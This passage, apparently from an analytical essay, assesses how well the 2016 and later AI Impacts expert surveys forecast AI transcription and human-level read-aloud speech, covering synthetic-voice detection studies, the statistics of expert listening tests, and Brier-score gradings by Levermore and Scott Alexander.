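*The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, found that people often mistook unlabelled AI voices for human ones. The researchers suggest that a calm synthetic voice may suit that kind of script particularly well. A novel with several characters arguing would be a harder test.

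Nobody appears to have published a blind test in which voice actors, sound engineers or other audio professionals try to tell a current synthetic voice from an actor reading the same passage. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) gives a reason for the general shortage of expert results. The most readily available experts are usually the people who built the system, and they are biased, so researchers ask untrained listeners for an overall impression instead. *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) did compare four experts with six other listeners, but they heard recordings of patients whose voices software had disguised.

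*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists features that can reveal a synthetic voice, including pitch, pauses, breaths and the small bursts of air at the beginnings and ends of words. People who edit speech for a living hear these features all day, so they may be better at detecting synthetic voices. Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths, so an expert would have had fewer clues in their experiments than in a normal recording. But breathing may be a misleading clue. In Barrington and colleagues' study, the worst performers mentioned it as often as inflection, while the best relied mainly on inflection.

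A little training does not help people much in detecting fake speech. Mai and colleagues played five examples of it to half of their participants before the test, which helped only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make them any better at identifying those voices. This suggests that the voices still sounded different from human speech in ways that listeners could learn to recognize with more experience.

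### How large an expert test would have to be

Suppose a sound engineer hears 100 pairs of recordings, each with an actor and a machine reading the same passage, and tries to identify the machine in each pair. An engineer who was only guessing would get about 50 right and would have about a 4% chance of getting 59 or more, so a score of 59 would be fairly good evidence that the engineer can hear a difference.

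If the test has only 20 pairs, the engineer needs at least 15 right to keep the chance of a lucky pass below 5%. An engineer who can hear a slight difference, and is right 60% of the time in the long run, will reach 15 only about one time in eight. The other seven times, the result won't be statistically significant, and a careless writer might report that experts can't tell the voices apart. With 100 pairs, the same engineer would reach the required 59 about 62% of the time. Detecting such a listener nine times out of ten requires a little over 200 pairs.

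A convincing pass would therefore need hundreds of judgments on full passages, preferably from several experts, since any one expert may have a poor ear. It would also need an agreed limit on how small a difference must be to count as none. With enough judgments, even a listener who is right 51% of the time will produce a statistically significant result, as Lavan and colleagues' second experiment came close to showing.

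### When machines reached the milestone

Machines had reached human level at reading single sentences to ordinary listeners by October 2024, when Lavan and colleagues ran their experiments. The cloning tool they used was already on sale, so a lab could have shown this earlier. NaturalSpeech may have reached that level in May 2022, since listeners who compared it directly with a human reader had no preference. But nobody asked those listeners which voice was the machine, and the case of VITS is a reason not to assume they couldn't have told. A reasonable estimate for when machines reached human level is between mid-2022 and October 2024. There is no comparable date for long passages, even with ordinary listeners.

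As of December 2026, no system had been shown to fool expert listeners, as the survey's milestone required. A leading lab might pass a proper test if it had many hours of one actor's recordings and could discard bad takes. But untrained listeners in 2026 could still pick out commercial voices more often than chance, from short clips and without a human version for comparison. An expert with a whole passage and an actor's reading of it would have a much easier task.

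## How the forecasts score

Two people graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023, three years before the end of the ten-year period. Both counted transcription as achieved and reading aloud as not yet achieved, although one of them had at first counted transcription as not achieved.

### The gradings of 2023

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 narrow tasks by February 2023, including transcription but not reading aloud. A task counted only if a lab had publicly achieved it. Under the survey's definition, a task is "feasible" if a lab could build the system within a year, so Levermore compared what AI had done 6.5 years after the survey with what respondents had predicted would be feasible within 5.5 years.

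In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to date each achievement. He dated transcription to 2022, four years before the median forecast of 2026. He left the date for reading aloud open; its median forecast was also 2026. Both forecasts come from the respondents who were given fixed probabilities, whose median answer for a 50% chance was ten years.

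Alexander's verdict on transcription depended on Levermore's. In the comments on Levermore's post, Alexander said he had planned to count transcription as unmet, citing Beaver's column on how badly recognisers did in everyday use. Levermore replied that AI was not quite as good as the best transcribers, but that the survey question was about a typical human. Alexander admitted he had misremembered the question and accepted Levermore's verdict.

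Levermore used the right standard but had limited evidence. It came mainly from OpenAI's comparison of Whisper with professional transcribers, which didn't test noise or accents separately. Another commenter tried Whisper on a noisy recording and thought the transcript was slightly worse than a typical person's. Experiments on accented speech in noise support Levermore's verdict, but they came out a year later.

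Alexander's essay is also inconsistent about transcription. Its first table dates the milestone to 2022, but two later tables, which cover the 2022 survey, mark it as not yet achieved.

### How the method changes the score

Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The median forecasts scored an average of 0.21 over the 32 tasks.

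For both speech tasks, the median respondent gave a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at ten, so Levermore had to estimate the probability they would have given at 5.5 years. Levermore rounded down to the five-year figure of 10%. A straight line between the two points gives 14%.

| | Forecast at 5.5 years | Transcription (met) | Read-aloud (unmet) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
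| Straight line | 14% | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Both averages are worse than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time. But respondents had made the same forecast for two tasks that turned out differently, and no single probability could have averaged better than 0.25.

Levermore thought that rounding down treated the respondents unfairly. It did for transcription, but it improved their scores on tasks that had not happened. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within four years and a 90% chance within six. Rounding down turns that into 50% at 5.5 years, which scores 0.25, while a straight line gives 80% and a worse score of 0.64. Across all 32 tasks the two effects nearly cancel. Using straight lines throughout, starting from 0% on the day of the survey, changes the overall score from 0.21 to 0.22.

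Whether transcription counts as met affects the score more than the rounding does. That task alone accounts for about an eighth of the total penalty. If Levermore had counted it as unmet, as Alexander first intended, the overall score would have improved to 0.19, even though AI would have been credited with one fewer task.

The respondents scored 0.21. Levermore found that they would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away (about 0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks at random gave 0.31, which Levermore took as a slight sign that the respondents knew which areas would progress fastest. But giving every task the same chance would have scored almost as well. By Levermore's estimate, the respondents expected AI to have achieved about nine of the 32 tasks, and a 28% chance (9 out of 32) for each task would have scored 0.22. So the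 respondents were about right on how many tasks AI would achieve, but their opinions about which ones hardly improved the score.

### Scoring the ten-year probabilities

Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because none of their dates had arrived. The first arrived in mid-2026, so the table scores the fixed-years group's median ten-year answers.

| | Forecast | Score if met | Score if not met |
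|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Read-aloud | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The transcription forecast scores 0.12, because speech recognisers had matched typical listeners well before mid-2026. If a system had to cope with every accent and every kind of noise to count, the score would be 0.42.

The reading-aloud forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task was feasible in mid-2026, which is still uncertain. If a lab passed a proper test with expert listeners in early 2027, after less than a year's work, the task might already have been feasible in mid-2026.

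The fixed-years group's average score for the two tasks is 0.19, or 0.34 on the strict reading of transcription. The fixed-probabilities group gave both tasks a 50% chance by the same date, so its score is 0.25 regardless of the outcome. The fixed-years group's 0.19 is better only because that group was more confident about transcription, and with so few respondents that may have been luck.

The aggregate forecast reached 50% before the tenth year for both tasks, so it was above 50% at ten years. It therefore scores better than 0.25 on transcription, and worse than 0.25 on reading aloud if that was not feasible by then.

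All these scores are for median answers, and most individuals probably did worse, because combining forecasts cancels out some of the individual errors. Suppose one respondent gave transcription a 30% chance and another gave it 100%. Their midpoint of 65% scores 0.12, but their own scores, 0.49 and 0, average about 0.25.

### How far off the median dates were

Brier scores depend on which date the grader chooses to check. A grader can also judge the forecasts by comparing the date by which respondents gave each milestone an even chance with the date AI reached it.

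Those dates are uncertain too, partly because a task may be feasible for up to a year before a lab demonstrates it. The first row of the table assumes this gap was a full year for Whisper. For reading aloud, the table includes an easier version of the milestone, with single sentences and ordinary listeners, because only that version has dates.

| Milestone and how it is dated | Date | Aggregate forecast | Median fixed-probabilities answer |
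|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, a year before Whisper's release | September 2021 | 2.5 years too late | 4.7 years too late |
| Transcription, Whisper's release | September 2022 | 1.5 years too late | 3.7 years too late |
| Transcription, published comparison with listeners | February 2024 | About right | 2.3 years too late |
| Easier read-aloud, early date | May 2022 | 3 years too late | 4 years too late |
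| Easier read-aloud, late date | October 2024 | 0.6 years too late | 1.6 years too late |
| Read-aloud as the survey worded it | Not shown by December 2026 | Probably too early | Still open |

Respondents expected AI to reach the transcription milestone somewhat later than it did, by nearly every dating. Even the earliest date is just after mid-2021, the point by which the median respondent gave it a 10% chance. The aggregate forecast was closer than the median answer.

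Respondents to the read-aloud question were too cautious if they had in mind a voice that could fool most people, but probably a little too optimistic if they took "expert listener" and "voice actor" literally. If a lab passed the full test in December 2026, the task might have been feasible since December 2025, half a year after the aggregate forecast's date. But current voices might already pass if someone ran the test, so the forecast could still turn out to be right.

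### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022. By Alexander's figures, the median respondent expected both speech milestones in 2027, one year later than in the 2016 survey. OpenAI released Whisper the month after the survey closed. Whisper must have been well into training while people were answering, so the correct forecast for transcription was probably zero years rather than the median respondent's five.

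If speech recognisers reached the milestone between late 2022 and early 2024, that forecast was three to five years too late. The 2016 respondents missed by about one year less, although they had seen six years' less progress. For reading aloud, the later date, 2027, has held up better because it is still to come.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey from 5 to 24 October 2023 and collected about 250 estimates for each task, up from 33 and 43 in 2016. They kept all the original tasks, including any they thought AI had already achieved. Whisper had been public for a year, so anyone who thought it met the standard for transcription would have had to answer zero years.

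The paper on the 2023 survey plots the new dates on a chart instead of listing them, but the order of the 39 tasks narrows them down. Reading aloud comes sixth and transcription seventh, both ahead of building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model, which respondents gave at least an even chance by 2028. The aggregate forecast for each speech task therefore reached 50% by 2028 at the latest. Respondents also expected reading aloud slightly before transcription, but the evidence so far points to the opposite order.

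Both forecasts became earlier after 2022. Among fixed-probabilities respondents, the average answer for a 50% chance, excluding extreme answers, fell by 2.7 years for transcription (p = 0.01) and 1.9 years for reading aloud (p = 0.07). If those figures count years from each survey rather than calendar years, more than a year of each drop comes from the time between surveys. The researchers ran the same test on 39 questions, so about two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone.

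The 2023 survey invited authors from four more publications, but this made almost no difference to the speech forecasts. The answers of people who had published at the two original conferences differed from everyone else's by less than a month on both tasks.

A fourth survey took place in 2024. Grace said in July 2025 that the results would be out soon, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described them as "coming soon" that October. AI Impacts' blog listed no results as of January 2026.

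### Why the dates did not come closer

Like the speech tasks, most of the tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys (15 of 18), even though the 2022 survey followed six years of rapid progress. Few individuals had changed their minds, since only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016.

Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded sensible instead of estimating a date. He draws on Platt's Law, Charles Platt's half-serious observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. A person with no detailed view of a problem may choose a distance that acknowledges its difficulty but still shows faith in the field. Someone who thinks "six years" sounds right will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI then achieves the task in 2023, the first forecast looks good and the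 second looks bad, even though the same habit produced both.

To test this, Alexander measured how far each date had moved between the two surveys. The dates would not have moved if people were estimating real dates and had learned nothing new, and would have moved by six years if people always gave the same number of years ahead. The median shift was three years.

The forecast dates for the speech tasks moved by only one year, so these tasks fit the theory less well than most. Respondents put them ten years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022, which suggests that the second group had noticed most of the progress. But many respondents may have been choosing a round number to mean "fairly soon", ten years in 2016 and five in 2022. The median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks in 2016, including running a five-kilometre race and writing simple Python code, and exactly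 five years for 16 of them in 2022.

Respondents may also have read the questions more strictly as the technology improved. In 2016, a system that could follow a Scottish speaker in a café would have seemed to meet the transcription standard. By 2022, people had seen automatic captions fail in video meetings, and the phrase "a variety of accents in a noisy environment" might have reminded them of those failures. If the task meant matching people in every accent and every kind of noise, 2027 was a defensible answer, because no system had done that by December 2026. Similarly, people who had heard a good synthetic voice read aloud would have learned how to tell it from a human one. The surveys didn't ask people how they understood the tasks, so this explanation is hard to check.

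The questionnaire itself may have misled people, because listing a task as a future achievement implies that nobody has done it yet. Alexander considered this explanation for tasks that AI had already achieved, such as poker, which an AI had mastered in 2019 but the 2022 respondents expected in 2027. Respondents might have assumed that they had misunderstood the question. But they did no better on five tasks that AI had not yet achieved when they answered. In the judges' view, ChatGPT achieved those tasks about three months after the survey, while the median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. Transcription is a similar case, since Whisper was not yet public.

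A simpler possibility is that most respondents, who received their tasks at random, didn't know much about speech technology. This would explain the round numbers and why respondents in 2022 missed a system that was only weeks from release. It doesn't explain why the dates moved later. For the speech tasks, though, the shift was only one year, and the 2016 medians came from so few people that surveying a different handful of researchers might easily have produced it.
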